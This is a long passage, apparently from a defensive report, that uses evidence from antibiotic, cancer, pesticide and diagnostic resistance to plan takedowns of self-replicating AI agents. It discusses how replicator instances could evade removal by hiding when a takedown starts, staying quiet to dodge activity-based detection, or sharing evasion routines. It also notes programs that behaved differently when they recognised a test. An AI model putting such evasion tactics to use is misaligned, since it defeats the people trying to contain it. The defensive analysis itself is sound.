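Containment in patients usually means pausing the drug so that ordinary cells can grow back. Britain's Medical Research Council tried pauses in the late 1940s. *Intermittent Dosage in the Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin* (Bignall, Clegg and colleagues, 1950) describes a trial that randomly assigned 45 patients to four schedules. Two groups took the drug only in alternate weeks or alternate months. The researchers hoped that resistant bacteria, which seemed to be at a disadvantage without the drug, would die out during the pauses. But resistance appeared after about the same time in every group, and in one patient the doctors first detected it during a pause.

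Trials of intermittent hormone treatment for prostate cancer were also disappointing. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* (2025) reports that patients did about as well on a fixed schedule of breaks as on continuous treatment.

*Adaptive therapy* instead sets the breaks by each patient's response. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, based it on a model of three competing types of cancer cell. In their trial at Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, patients took the hormone-blocking drug abiraterone until their level of PSA, a protein in the blood that roughly tracks the size of the tumour, had fallen by half. They stopped until it returned to its original level, then started again. Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution-based mathematical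 models significantly prolong response to abiraterone*, reported these results:

| | Adaptive treatment | Continuous treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still in the trial without progression | 4 | 0 |
| Alive at the time of the report | 7 | 0 |

The patients on adaptive treatment spent 46% of their time off the drug. Such large differences are unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the trial was not randomized. The researchers drew the comparison group from hospital records of patients who met the entry requirements but had chosen standard treatment. People who volunteer for an experimental schedule may differ from those who don't, and the volunteers also had their PSA checked more often.

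Zhang and colleagues proposed an explanation for why intermittent treatment had failed. In one major trial, patients first took the drugs continuously for eight months and could pause only if their PSA was very low. By then, few ordinary cells would have been left to compete with the resistant ones. This explanation is plausible, but its support comes from simulations.

A randomised trial, *ANZadapt*, is comparing adaptive with continuous treatment for advanced prostate cancer. ANZUP, a cancer trials group in Australia and New Zealand, runs it with partners in the Netherlands. The trial planned to enrol 168 people (registry entry, *Comparing treatment strategies for advanced prostate cancer*) and was still following its patients in 2026. A different trial reported in May 2026 that 45 of 78 patients who had responded well to hormone treatment were able to stay off it for 18 months (CancerNetwork,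 *ADT/ARPI Suspension Displays Feasibility in Responders With Metastatic HSPC*, 2026). That trial used a single long pause after a strong response, so it did not test whether ordinary cells can hold back resistant ones. In September 2026, *Lessons from oncology* (Huijben, Boampong and colleagues, 2026) still described the clinical evidence for adaptive therapy as pilot studies.

Pauses on a fixed schedule have failed in randomised trials, and pauses guided by each patient's response have succeeded only in a small, non-randomised trial. Defenders would find response-guided pauses hard to copy because they require a measure of population size that includes the resistant cells. PSA can serve as that measure if, as Zhang and colleagues assume, all types of cancer cell produce about the same amount of it. Defenders' counts leave out hidden instances, so defenders could not tell when to resume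 the campaign.

### Whether defenders could contain a replicator

Containment works only if ordinary instances hold back evasive ones, most likely by competing for hardware that can run a large model. But the ordinary *E. coli* gave little protection when they filled only a quarter to a third of the available space. If a replicator had reached one in a hundred suitable machines, its instances would face almost no competition from each other. This is likely early in an outbreak, when removal is easiest.

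How well containment works also depends on whether evasion slows an instance's copying. If it doesn't, containment can usually only delay the evaders. Their share falls again only if ordinary instances multiply faster than they do between takedowns.

A small slowdown would not achieve this. Without the drug, the resistant *E. coli* grew about 10% more slowly than ordinary ones. If stealthy instances in the first worked example copied themselves 10% more slowly, their odds would fall by only about a quarter while the population recovered, and each full cycle would still multiply those odds by about 12 instead of 16.

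A gentler takedown changes the mix less but also leaves less time for recovery. Suppose it removes half of the ordinary instances and none of the stealthy ones, much as a course of abiraterone halves a patient's PSA. The ratio of stealthy to ordinary instances then doubles. Ordinary instances regain their old number after one doubling, but the ratio returns to its old value only if the stealthy instances don't grow in the meantime. Adaptive therapy therefore needs ordinary cells to suppress resistant ones almost completely. In the prostate trial, the data suggested that this suppression, relative to the effect of resistant cells on ordinary ones, was two to three times as strong as the researchers had assumed. Simulations of the four patients who remained stable suggested that it was strong enough to shrink their resistant populations.

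Nobody knows whether evasion puts AI agents at a similar disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues could not measure the disadvantage of resistance directly, so they inferred it from ordinary cells being in the majority before treatment. The same inference would be weaker for a replicator that began spreading a few weeks ago, because a stealthy variant might be rare only since it is new. An agent might also hide only when it notices signs of a takedown, as Ofria's programs held back only when they recognised his test. Evasion would then put it at little or no disadvantage the rest of the time.

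Even if containment were possible, the instances that defenders spared would keep doing harm. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that for some infections, such as bacterial meningitis, no number of bacteria is acceptable. Most harmful replicators would be closer to this case than to a slow-growing tumour. Under the rule from the prostate trial, a population of 10,000 instances would cycle between about 5,000 and 10,000 for years, while the instances stole data, broke into new networks and perhaps learned from each takedown. A patient can agree to live with a tumour, but defenders can't agree to these harms on behalf of every infected machine's owner.

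The case for deliberately keeping instances alive is therefore weak. The experiments give more support to a short delay. If a takedown would remove only the instances that are easy to shut down, and a measure that also reaches the evaders will be ready within days, it may be better to wait and use both together. A longer wait gives the replicator more time to do harm, spread and produce new evaders.

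### Two drugs at once

The evidence for combinations is much stronger, and they don't require keeping any of the microbes alive. It began with the failure of streptomycin on its own. John Crofton, a doctor who worked on the Medical Research Council's first trial of the drug, recalls in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004) that patients improved and then often got worse as their bacteria became resistant. In the first six months, 4 of 55 patients on streptomycin died, compared with 15 of 52 on bed rest alone. In the next six months, 8 more patients died in the streptomycin group and 9 more in the bed-rest group, so the drug's advantage had mostly gone. Bignall and colleagues report that 35 of 41 patients from this trial developed strongly resistant bacteria, usually within two months.

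Resistant bacteria were present from the start of treatment. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) describes measurements by the bacteriologist Marjorie Pyle in which the resistant share rose from 1 in 88,750 to 1 in 367 over five weeks of treatment, tripling each week on average. The worked example assumes that replicators follow the same pattern seen here in patients.

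The Medical Research Council then added a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), and published the results in *Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin and Para-Amino-Salicylic Acid* (1950). A further trial varied the dose of PAS. Kerantzas and Jacobs give the share of patients whose bacteria became resistant to streptomycin:

| Treatment | Resistant to streptomycin |
|---|---|
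| Streptomycin alone | 70% after 120 days |
| Streptomycin with PAS | at most 9% |
| Streptomycin every three days, with PAS | 0% |
| Later trial: streptomycin with 20 g of PAS a day | 7% after five months |
| Later trial: streptomycin with 5 g of PAS a day | 41% after five months |

The smaller dose of PAS was enough to help the patients, but resistance was nearly six times as common as with the larger dose. A second takedown measure could likewise improve the visible results while being too weak to stop the instances that evade the first. Defenders could check for this by testing the second measure on those instances alone.

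Tuberculosis also provides a reason to add a third measure, even though a third drug brought no benefit in the leukaemia model described earlier. When doctors began to use isoniazid together with streptomycin and PAS, about 1% to 3% of patients caught bacteria that already resisted one of these drugs. With three drugs, these patients still had two that worked. Kerantzas and Jacobs also estimate that, if resistance to each drug needs a separate mutation, only one bacterium in 10¹⁵ would resist all three, while a severe case involves at most about 10¹⁰ bacteria. However, Huijben and colleagues report in their 2026 review that mixtures of cancer drugs typically have only limited benefits over single drugs.

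AI agents may be closer to cancer in this respect, because a capable agent could find one method that defeats several measures. Agents that communicate could also combine partial solutions. Huijben and colleagues point out that exchanging genes can similarly bring together resistance to different drugs.

The tuberculosis drugs worked well only if patients received the full combination. Crofton and his colleagues in Edinburgh traced failed treatment to resistance caused by poor prescribing or by patients not taking their drugs as directed. After dealing with these problems, they achieved a 100% cure rate for tuberculosis of the lungs. A shutdown campaign could fail in the same way if some network owners apply both measures and others apply only one. On the networks with only one measure, instances that evade it would survive and multiply. They could then spread to other networks and produce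 variants that evade both.

HIV treatment improved as doctors moved from weak single drugs to strong combinations. The chance that a patient's virus would become resistant within a year fell from over 80% in the early 1990s to under 10% in the early 2010s, according to *The clarifying role of time series data in the population genetics of HIV* (2021). Better drugs may also have changed how resistance arises. In *More effective drugs lead to harder selective sweeps* (2016), Feder, Rhee and colleagues studied viral sequences from 6,717 patients treated between 1989 and 2013. They concluded that resistance to the early drugs tended to arise several times in the same patient, with the resistant lines spreading together, while with better drugs a single resistant line usually spread alone.

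The evidence for this change is indirect. A population loses most of its genetic variety when a single line takes over, but keeps more when several do. Feder and colleagues estimated variety from the number of ambiguous letters in one sequence per patient. *On the unfounded enthusiasm for soft selective sweeps II* (2018) is sceptical of such inferences, and the 2021 paper, from the same research group, considers a second explanation for the pattern. The team also corrected errors in 140 sequences, which had little effect on the conclusions. None of this casts doubt on the fall in resistance itself.

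If the inference is right, defenders could use a similar comparison to judge a takedown. If the survivors belong to many unrelated variants that evaded removal in different ways, evasion was easy, and the same takedown method is likely to fail again. If nearly all the survivors descend from one variant, evasion was probably rare, and a measure aimed at that variant might remove the rest. But instances that share what they learn could all have copied one rare discovery, even if they are unrelated, so defenders would need to compare the survivors' evasion methods as well as their ancestry.

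### A second, different strike

The cancer researchers Robert Gatenby, Jingsong Zhang and Joel Brown proposed the two-strike approach for tumours in 2019, drawing on how species go extinct. Doctors normally continue a successful drug until it stops working, by which time the tumour is large and resistant. The researchers suggested switching to a different treatment while the first still seemed to be working.

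Clinical evidence is still lacking, and the support so far comes mainly from simulations such as those by Dabi and colleagues. *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support* (2023) lists a prostate cancer trial that was enrolling patients, along with proposed trials in two rarer cancers, Ewing sarcoma and rhabdomyosarcoma.

The argument for a second strike partly applies to replicators, since a small population is less likely to contain an instance that evades the second measure. But a tumour may also be unable to recover once it falls below a certain size, because its cells depend on one another (*When effective anticancer therapies are, in fact, destabilizing*, 2026). A replicator usually has no such minimum, because one forgotten machine can start a new chain of copies. The exception is a population that shares a scarce resource, such as a worm whose instances all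 rely on a few GPU machines.

The second strike may be more effective if evading the first makes an instance more vulnerable to the second. Cancer researchers call this a *double bind*. For example, a takedown that finds instances by their heavy network traffic would miss those that communicate little. These probably copy themselves slowly and find new targets less often, so steady patching might outpace them. Patching would be much less effective if the survivors were quiet for most of the day and spread quickly for the rest.

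The two strikes must also have different targets, and defenders should time the second according to the state of the population. Alternating measures on a schedule may achieve little. Huijben and colleagues summarise a study of seven intensive care units in five European countries, in which resistance was no lower when hospitals rotated antibiotics over time than when they gave different antibiotics to different patients.

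Doctors can watch a tumour for weeks before they switch drugs. A replicator could recover from a takedown within hours or days, so defenders would need to have the second measure ready before starting the first, and to use it even when the count of replicators was low and the campaign appeared successful. Tuberculosis treatment requires similar persistence, since the standard course lasts six months.

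Huijben and colleagues note that resistance to cancer drugs evolves separately in each patient, so the same drugs remain useful for the next one. But resistance to antibiotics and pesticides builds up across whole populations, and useful chemicals are lost over time. Defenders may face a similar problem. If operators or agents learn how earlier campaigns worked, a pair of measures that succeeded against one replicator may be less effective against the next. This is a reason to keep the details of the second strike secret even after it has worked.

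## Pest and weed control: refuges, mixtures and eradication

Insects and weeds that survive in one field spread to the next, so farmers face resistance across whole regions rather than in individual patients, as in medicine. They slow it by leaving some pests untreated and by combining chemicals, and in a few places they have eradicated a pest. Leaving pests untreated works because insects mate, so it is a poor model for software. The evidence on combining chemicals and on eradication is more useful for planning a shutdown.

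### How a refuge delays resistance

Since 1996, farmers have grown Bt crops, which carry genes from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and make proteins that kill certain insects. They now cover huge areas, so they select strongly for insects that can survive the proteins. The entomologist Bruce Tabashnik writes in *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (2025) that early models predicted resistance in as little as three years.

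Farmers delay resistance by planting part of their land with an ordinary version of the crop. This part is a *refuge*, where susceptible insects survive. An insect has two copies of each gene, one from each parent. The strategy works best when resistance is *recessive*, meaning that only insects with two resistant copies are protected. The Bt crop then kills all but the very few insects that have both. Insects from the refuge vastly outnumber these survivors, so a survivor nearly always mates with an insect from the refuge. Each of their offspring inherits one resistant copy and one ordinary copy, and dies if it feeds on the Bt crop.

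If one gene copy in 1,000 is resistant, about one insect in 500 has one resistant copy and only about one in a million has two. Nearly all the resistant copies are therefore in insects with just one, which the crop can still kill.

The plants must make enough insecticide to kill insects with one copy of a resistance gene, or resistance stops being recessive in practice. Resistance genes must also be rare at the start, because two survivors that mate produce fully resistant offspring. The refuge must be large enough to supply mates and close enough for them to reach the survivors. In Arizona, refuges within 0.75 km of Bt cotton consistently supplied moths, according to *A Primer for Using Transgenic Insecticidal Cotton in Developing Countries*.

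### Twenty-five years of Bt crops

Entomologists count resistance by "cases". A case is the response of one pest species in one country to one Bt protein. By 2020 they had monitoring data on 73 cases. In 26 of them, at least some populations had evolved *practical resistance*, meaning more than half of the insects are resistant and the Bt crop works less well in the field. Another 17 cases showed an inherited loss of susceptibility but no reported loss of control. The remaining 30 showed no decrease in susceptibility. In August 2024, Tabashnik updated the count to 30 cases of practical resistance out of 80.

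The pink bollworm, a moth whose larvae eat the seeds inside cotton bolls, provides the clearest comparison between countries. Arizona's farmers had to plant refuges of ordinary cotton, and most did. *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that ordinary cotton made up more than a quarter of the state's cotton area every year from 1996 to 2005. The moth stayed susceptible to Bt cotton throughout.

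India required refuges of at least 20%, but farmers generally didn't plant them. Legal planting of Bt cotton began there in 2002, and researchers found resistance in moths from a population they sampled in 2008. Farmers had begun growing cotton with two Bt proteins in 2006, but by 2015 resistance to both was widespread.

The moth may have originated in or near India, so its Indian populations might have evolved resistance because they had more genetic variety. Fabrick and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing resistant moths from India's fields with strains bred for resistance in American and Chinese laboratories. Mutations in the same genes accounted for resistance in all three countries. American and Chinese moths could therefore have evolved it too, and the team concludes that management made the difference. But cotton farming in these countries differs in many other ways, so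 the comparison can't isolate the effect of refuges.

China's experience is more persuasive because resistance there rose and then fell. It increased slightly between 2008 and 2010, after years in which only about 13% of the cotton in the Yangtze valley was ordinary. Farmers then switched to a hybrid seed for its lower cost and better yields. About a quarter of this seed grows into ordinary plants, which formed a refuge scattered through every field, and the moths became susceptible again. According to models, the extra ordinary cotton was enough to explain the recovery if resistant moths do worse than others where there is no insecticide.

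### Why a refuge fails against copies that do not mate

An evasive instance makes evasive copies no matter how many ordinary instances defenders leave running nearby. Some insects, such as many aphids, also reproduce without mating. Crowder and Carrière (2009), in *Comparing the refuge strategy for managing the evolution of insect resistance*, modelled how long a refuge would delay resistance in such pests. The table gives the number of generations until half of the insects are resistant, if one gene copy in 1,000 confers resistance at the start and resistance is recessive and has no disadvantage.

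| Share of land left as refuge | Both sexes have two gene copies, and they mate | Males have one gene copy, and they mate | No mating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 118 | 7 | 6 |
| 30% | 438 | 14 | 12 |
| 50% | over 1,000 | 25 | 20 |

The figures for pests that don't mate follow from the odds rule in the first worked example. With a 10% refuge, one susceptible insect in ten survives and every resistant one does, so the odds of resistance grow tenfold per generation. If one insect in a million is resistant at the start, half the population is resistant after six generations. A larger refuge slows this only because the treatment then kills a smaller share of the susceptible insects.

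The same thing happens if defenders leave a fifth of the machines in that example untouched. About 24% of ordinary instances and 84% of stealthy ones then survive each takedown, so the odds that an instance is stealthy rise by a factor of 3.5 instead of 16. After one round the stealthy share is 3.4% rather than 14%, but only because 2,376 ordinary instances survive instead of 495. The number of stealthy instances is slightly higher, at 84 instead of 80, and the population needs only about two doublings to recover instead of four.

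Crowder and Carrière did find conditions in which refuges work without mating. If resistance reduces an insect's survival in the refuge by a fraction *c* but protects it completely on the Bt crop, resistance declines when the refuge's share of the land is greater than

1/(1 + *c*)

In studies of insects feeding on plants, resistance to Bt reduced survival by 23% on average. With that reduction, the refuge would have to cover more than 81% of the land. Defenders who relied on a similar disadvantage would have to leave more than four-fifths of a replicator's instances alone.

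Refuges also work for longer if resistance is incomplete. If resistant insects survive only a tenth as well on the Bt crop as they do elsewhere, a 30% refuge delays resistance in non-mating pests for 66 generations instead of 12. The delay is indefinite if resistance also reduces survival in the refuge by 30%. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* (Carrière and Tabashnik, 2023) links both traits to slower resistance in field records.

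A takedown that removes nine in ten of even the evasive instances should reach every machine it can, leaving no refuge. Farmers gain from keeping an insecticide useful because they expect to grow the same crop for decades and can tolerate some pests. But defenders who want to end an outbreak gain nothing from sparing ordinary instances unless the population is crowded enough for containment to work.

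### Merging and shared code

Software can combine in ways that aphids cannot. Developers sometimes merge two AI models by averaging their weights, and agents can copy code from each other. If replicators often merged or copied code, ordinary instances might in principle dilute an evasive trait, as refuge insects dilute resistance.

The table's middle column suggests that mating alone isn't enough for a refuge to dilute resistance. Mites, thrips and whiteflies mate, yet a 10% refuge delays their resistance by only one generation more than it does in pests that never mate. Their males have a single copy of each gene, so a resistant copy always protects the male that carries it. Dilution also needs an ordinary copy that masks the resistant one. Even when both sexes have two copies, the 118 generations fall to three if one resistant copy is enough for full protection.

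An agent usually resembles those males, because it has one start-up file and one harness. If two agents combined their code and the result included a working evasive routine, no second version would switch it off. Dilution is more plausible with model weights, since evasive behaviour stored in one model's weights might weaken when a program averages them with another's. This is conjecture, and a replicator, unlike a moth, can reproduce without a mate. If merging weakened evasion, each takedown would favour the instances that didn't merge.

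Merging would also have to be frequent. Some aphids mate only once in several generations, and Crowder and Carrière note that resistance evolves more slowly in such species when they mate more often.

Code sharing between agents is likely to make a refuge harmful. An agent that sends an evasive routine to another keeps its own copy, so the number of evaders rises even if no agent replicates itself. Any ordinary instance that defenders had spared could receive the routine. If instances learned as fast as the agents on the ExploitGym message board, a refuge could turn into a population of evaders within a day.

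### Two insecticides in one plant

Combining measures doesn't depend on mating, so the farm evidence on mixtures transfers better. The first example is cotton that makes two Bt proteins. Tabashnik lists the ideal conditions for such a crop: resistance to one protein gives no protection against the other, each protein kills nearly all susceptible insects, resistance to both is rare and recessive, refuges are abundant, and nobody grows single-protein plants at the same time.

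Australia and the United States both moved from one protein to two, against closely related moths of the genus *Helicoverpa*.

| | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Refuge with the single-protein cotton | 70% | At least 4% |
| Moths when the two-protein cotton arrived | Susceptible to both proteins | Already resistant to the first |
| Years in which farmers grew both kinds of cotton | None | Eight |
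| Later result | Still susceptible to both | Resistant to both |

American farmers gained much less from the second protein because many moths already survived the first, so those moths in effect faced only one insecticide. Growing both kinds of cotton at once made this worse, because the single-protein fields kept producing moths that needed only one more adaptation. A shutdown campaign runs the same two risks if it adds its second measure late or on only some networks. The two countries also had different moth species and very different refuges, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the difference was due to timing.

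### Herbicide mixtures

Weed scientists have compared mixing with rotation, in which farmers change herbicides from year to year. *Managing the evolution of herbicide resistance* (2016) analysed records from 105 grain farms in central Illinois, where the weed waterhemp was becoming resistant to glyphosate. The researchers looked for the best predictors of resistance among 66 features of the farms (Hager, 2015, *Slowing the Evolution of Weed Resistance to Herbicides*). Management was the most important predictor, while the density of the weed and the distance to infested fields were not important.

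Fields that received an average of 2.5 kinds of herbicide per application were 83 times less likely to select for resistant waterhemp within four to six years than fields that received 1.5. Rotating herbicides annually was associated with more resistance. The factor of 83 comes from farm records rather than an experiment, and farmers who mix herbicides may differ in other ways, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The researchers stressed that every herbicide in the mixture must work against the weed. Eight years later, one of them warned that mixing only delays resistance, according to Illinois Extension's *Tank-mixing herbicides may not be enough to avoid herbicide resistance*.

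Rotation has done poorly in simulations too. *Theoretical assessment of persistence and adaptation in weeds with complex life cycles*, a study of Johnsongrass, found that alternating two herbicides didn't reduce the risk of resistance, and that frequent switching favoured plants resistant to both. Weeds that resisted one herbicide grew so fast in the years it was used that they more than made up for their losses in the other years. But rotation can still keep weed numbers down. The study cites a field experiment on another weed, blackgrass, in which yearly rotation reduced density by an average of 59% over seven years compared with using one type of herbicide.

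The strongest warning about mixtures also comes from blackgrass. In *Evolution of generalist resistance to herbicide mixtures reveals a trade-off*, Comont, Lowe and colleagues (2020) collected seed from 132 wheat fields on 71 English farms and compared the plants' resistance with each field's spraying history. The plants had two kinds of resistance. Specialist resistance comes from a mutation that changes the protein a herbicide attacks, so it protects only against herbicides with that target. Generalist resistance comes from increased production of enzymes that break down many different herbicides.

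Blackgrass from fields with a history of heavier herbicide mixing had less specialist resistance and more generalist resistance. These plants were less resistant to cycloxydim, against which blackgrass had only specialist defences. They were just as resistant as other plants to fenoxaprop and mesosulfuron, because the extra generalist resistance offset the loss of specialist resistance.

Comont and colleagues acknowledge that this too is a correlation, but they cite experiments with similar results. Bacteria exposed to both an antibiotic and a bacteriophage (a virus that attacks bacteria) quickly evolved to grow in protective films, which shielded them from both. Attempts to control cockroaches with mixed insecticides failed when the insects evolved a general resistance.

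Whether a mixture slows resistance seems to depend on how strong it is. In *Herbicide mixtures at high doses slow the evolution of resistance*, Lagator, Vogwill and colleagues (2013) exposed a single-celled alga to one, two or three herbicides. Mixtures slowed resistance best when each herbicide was at or near the dose that would stop growth by itself. At low doses they didn't slow it, and adding more herbicides tended to select for general resistance. Hardy (2022) simulated pesticide use in *Delaying quantitative resistance to pesticides and antibiotics*. Using two pesticides together was the best strategy when it completely stopped reproduction from the start. Once pests were partly resistant, it was better to alternate the pesticides or use them in different places.

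*Determinants of optimal insecticide resistance management strategies* seems to conflict with the alga results on dose. Mixtures were best in 74% of its simulations of insecticide use, and in most of those the better mixture used half the normal dose of each insecticide. But the model included only specialist resistance, not the kind of adaptation that weak mixtures favoured in the alga.

### Measures with a common weakness

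A replicator's evasion would be general if it defeated several measures for the same reason. For example, an instance that stays inactive for long periods might escape searches for unusual network traffic, heavy hardware use and suspicious behaviour, because all three depend on detecting activity. Adding a fourth way to detect activity would do little to stop it.

Suppose ten instances evade only one measure, ten evade only another, and one evades both. Using either measure alone leaves 11 survivors, and the other measure could still remove ten of them. Using both leaves only the instance that evades both. Defenders are better off with one survivor than with 11, but its descendants will all evade both measures, and competitive release may speed their growth if the population was crowded. This may be how mixing herbicides favoured general resistance in blackgrass over many seasons.

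The herbicide results therefore strengthen the case for combining measures that fail for different reasons, and they are no reason to go back to single measures. If every measure in a plan depends on detection, defenders could add network isolation or patching. They should also avoid weakening each measure to make the combination cheaper.

### Eradicating the pink bollworm

In the early 2000s, the US cotton industry moved from managing the pink bollworm to trying to eradicate it from all the cotton areas of the United States and neighbouring northern Mexico. *Advances and Challenges of Using the Sterile Insect Technique* describes how sterile moths had kept the pest from settling in California's San Joaquin Valley since 1968. Elsewhere, it cost the industry about $32 million a year.

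The programme reversed the refuge strategy. From 2006, regulators allowed Arizona's farmers to plant Bt cotton without refuges, and the programme released sterile moths over the fields instead. A rare resistant survivor would then most likely mate with a sterile moth and leave no offspring. According to Tabashnik, the programme made two or three releases per field each week from April to October, and released 11.4 billion moths in Arizona between 2006 and 2014. Each hectare of Bt cotton received 400 moths a week, and each hectare of ordinary cotton, where more wild moths could survive, received 4,000. In simulations, Bt cotton and sterile moths together suppressed the pest more than their separate effects would suggest.

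From 2010 to 2018, inspectors found no larvae in 86,413 bolls of ordinary cotton. If those bolls were a random sample, the infestation rate was below about one in 29,000, with 95% confidence. The US Department of Agriculture declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton-growing areas in 2018. Insecticide use on cotton fell by 82%, and farmers saved $192 million between 2014 and 2019.

Releasing sterile moths becomes more effective as the pest becomes rarer, which makes it especially useful near the end of a campaign. Suppose a hectare has 400 sterile moths and mating is random. A wild moth's chance of finding a fertile mate is 50% if there are 400 wild moths, 9% if there are 40 and 1% if there are four. Nobody has to find the last wild moths, whereas a search for infected machines has to find every remaining instance, and each is harder to find than the one before.

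Replicators don't need mates, so defenders can't copy this method directly. They may be able to copy its main advantage if instances depend on one another. Index poisoning, for example, should work better as the number of real records in a botnet's directory falls. It wouldn't affect an agent that never consults other instances.

The inspections are easier to imitate. Resistant and susceptible larvae could both survive in ordinary cotton, so the searches covered both. Easily infected decoy machines could serve the same purpose for a replicator, although an instance that seldom spreads might take a long time to reach one. The searches also continued for eight years after the first season without larvae, whereas a takedown often ends when the visible activity stops.

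The pink bollworm still lives in other cotton-growing countries, so it could return. The New World screwworm, whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals, has already returned to the United States, which eliminated it decades ago using sterile flies. In November 2026, *USDA reports 61 New World screwworm cases in 30-day period* (Vilhauer, 2026) described new infestations in three states. A network that defenders have cleared could likewise be reinfected while copies of the agent run elsewhere, and copies can cross the internet in minutes. Its owners would need to keep their patches, changed passwords and decoys in place long after the last local instance had gone.

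## Cases in which detection and removal selected for hiding

Defenders who clean infected machines usually have to recognise an instance of an agent before they can remove it, so an instance can survive just by going unrecognised. A herbicide, by contrast, kills weeds whether or not the farmer has noticed them, so the closest natural parallels are organisms that people identify with a test, or by eye, and then kill. Forms that escape recognition have become common among malaria parasites in the Horn of Africa, chlamydia bacteria in Sweden and weeds in Chinese rice fields.

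### Malaria parasites that lack the tested protein

Most rapid malaria tests in Africa detect HRP2, a protein that the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* makes in abundance. Parasites that have lost the HRP2 gene can go undetected. Most of the tests also react to a similar protein, HRP3, so the parasites most likely to go undetected have lost both genes. Ethiopia introduced rapid tests in 2004, and its health workers must confirm malaria with a rapid test or a microscope before they treat it. Most clinics have only the rapid test, so a parasite it misses may go untreated and keep spreading.

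*Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (Feleke, Reichert and colleagues, 2021) estimated how often this happens. The team gave two rapid tests to 12,572 people with symptoms of malaria at 108 health facilities near Ethiopia's borders. Both tests detect HRP2, and one also detects LDH, another of the parasite's proteins. Of the 2,714 people who tested positive, 13.3% were positive for LDH alone. The team analysed 176 of these samples genetically, and about 73% had no detectable HRP2 gene. By multiplying the two percentages, the team estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of cases because of the deletion. The figure was 14.9% in the Tigray region and 1.1% in Gambella.

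The HRP2 deletion seems to have spread recently and fast. When one mutant's descendants take over quickly, they also share the DNA next to the mutation, because recombination has had little time to shuffle it. Feleke and colleagues found that parasites without the HRP2 gene were almost identical along all 28,000 letters of DNA compared beside the gap, while parasites with the gene differed within a short distance of it. The DNA around missing HRP3 genes varied widely. They therefore propose that parasites lost HRP3 first, several times and for unknown reasons, and that testing and treatment then strongly favoured those that lost HRP2 as well.

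This genetic pattern is good evidence of selection, but it doesn't show what caused it. Parasites with such deletions are also common in South America, where rapid tests have rarely guided treatment, so something other than testing can favour them. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* reports that they were already circulating in Ethiopia before HRP2 tests were widely used. That fits the idea that the tests selected from standing variation, the more dangerous source of evaders in the models of removal.

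Neighbouring Eritrea introduced rapid tests in 2006 and was investigating false negatives by 2015, according to *Epidemiology of mutant Plasmodium falciparum parasites lacking histidine-rich protein 2/3 genes*. The investigators found no fault in the tests or in how people used them. *Major Threat to Malaria Control Programs by Plasmodium falciparum* then reported that 21 of 26 infected patients at one hospital and 10 of 24 at another had parasites without the HRP2 gene. In Mizan Aman, Ethiopia, a rapid test missed 26 of 29 infections, and *Molecular, Transcriptomic, and Proteomic Characterization of Plasmodium Infections that Evade Detection* found that parasites in 27 of the 29 lacked both the HRP2 and HRP3 genes. These samples are small, and the missed infections in Mizan Aman also had fewer parasites, which makes them harder for any rapid test to detect. They still show that a test can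 miss most infections in one place while working well in another.

The World Health Organization's criterion is that a country should change its tests when deletions cause HRP2 tests to miss more than 5% of cases. Some threshold is reasonable because tests for LDH have performed poorly, so an early switch could cause more missed infections than it prevented. But a threshold of 5% suits a trait that spreads over years. In the first worked example, where each takedown multiplied the odds of stealth by 16, a single takedown would raise the stealthy share from 5% to 46%.

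Eritrea stopped relying on HRP2 tests in 2016. Two years later, 9.4% of 715 samples lacked the HRP2 gene, a far smaller share than at the two hospitals. But the later samples came from other parts of the country, so it is unclear how much of the difference was due to the switch. The share reached 27% in one zone, too high for Eritrea to go back to the old tests.

Some parasites may now escape both detection and treatment. LSHTM's *Study reveals emerging malaria drug resistance and diagnostic challenges* describes a mutation in Eritrea that is linked to partial resistance to artemisinin-based drugs and is more common in parasites with the deletions. *High prevalence and emerging positive association of kelch13 R622I* (Zeleke, Fola and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar association in northern Ethiopia. The two traits may occur together by chance, in a lineage that was spreading anyway. A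 better test would find these parasites, but the usual drugs might not clear them. A replicator that is good at hiding could likewise be hard to remove once defenders find it.

### A chlamydia strain that two companies' tests missed

Sweden provides stronger evidence that a test caused the spread, because its counties used different tests. Most laboratories bought theirs from Abbott, Roche or Becton Dickinson, and all three tests targeted part of a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that chlamydia bacteria carry. One strain had lost 377 base pairs of the plasmid, including the part that the Abbott and Roche tests targeted. The Becton Dickinson test targeted a different part, so it still detected the strain.

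*Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* describes the first sign of trouble, an unexpected 25% fall in chlamydia cases in Halland County in 2006. Two researchers there, Ripa and Nilsson, ran samples through their usual Abbott test and a second test that detects a gene outside the plasmid. They found that 13% of the samples were positive only on the second test.

Herrmann, Törner and colleagues (2008), in *Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden*, then compared counties by the test they had used.

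| | Abbott or Roche counties | Becton Dickinson counties |
|---|---|---|
| Positive tests, first half of 2004 | 7.8% | 7.9% |
| Positive tests, first half of 2005 | 7.5% | 7.8% |
| Positive tests, first half of 2006 | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| Variant's share of cases, late 2006 to early 2007 | 20–64% | 7–19% |

Herrmann and colleagues cite an estimate that the tests missed about 8,000 cases in 2006. The variant was new, since 46 of 48 samples from different places were identical at every site the team examined. *Chlamydia trachomatis samples testing falsely negative in the Aptima Combo 2 test* cites an estimate that the variant emerged between 2000 and 2002, so it took about five years to reach a majority of cases in some areas.

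Counties that used Becton Dickinson tests also had the variant, probably because people carried it across county borders. Evasive instances of an AI agent could similarly spread to other networks from those that carry out only part of a shutdown campaign.

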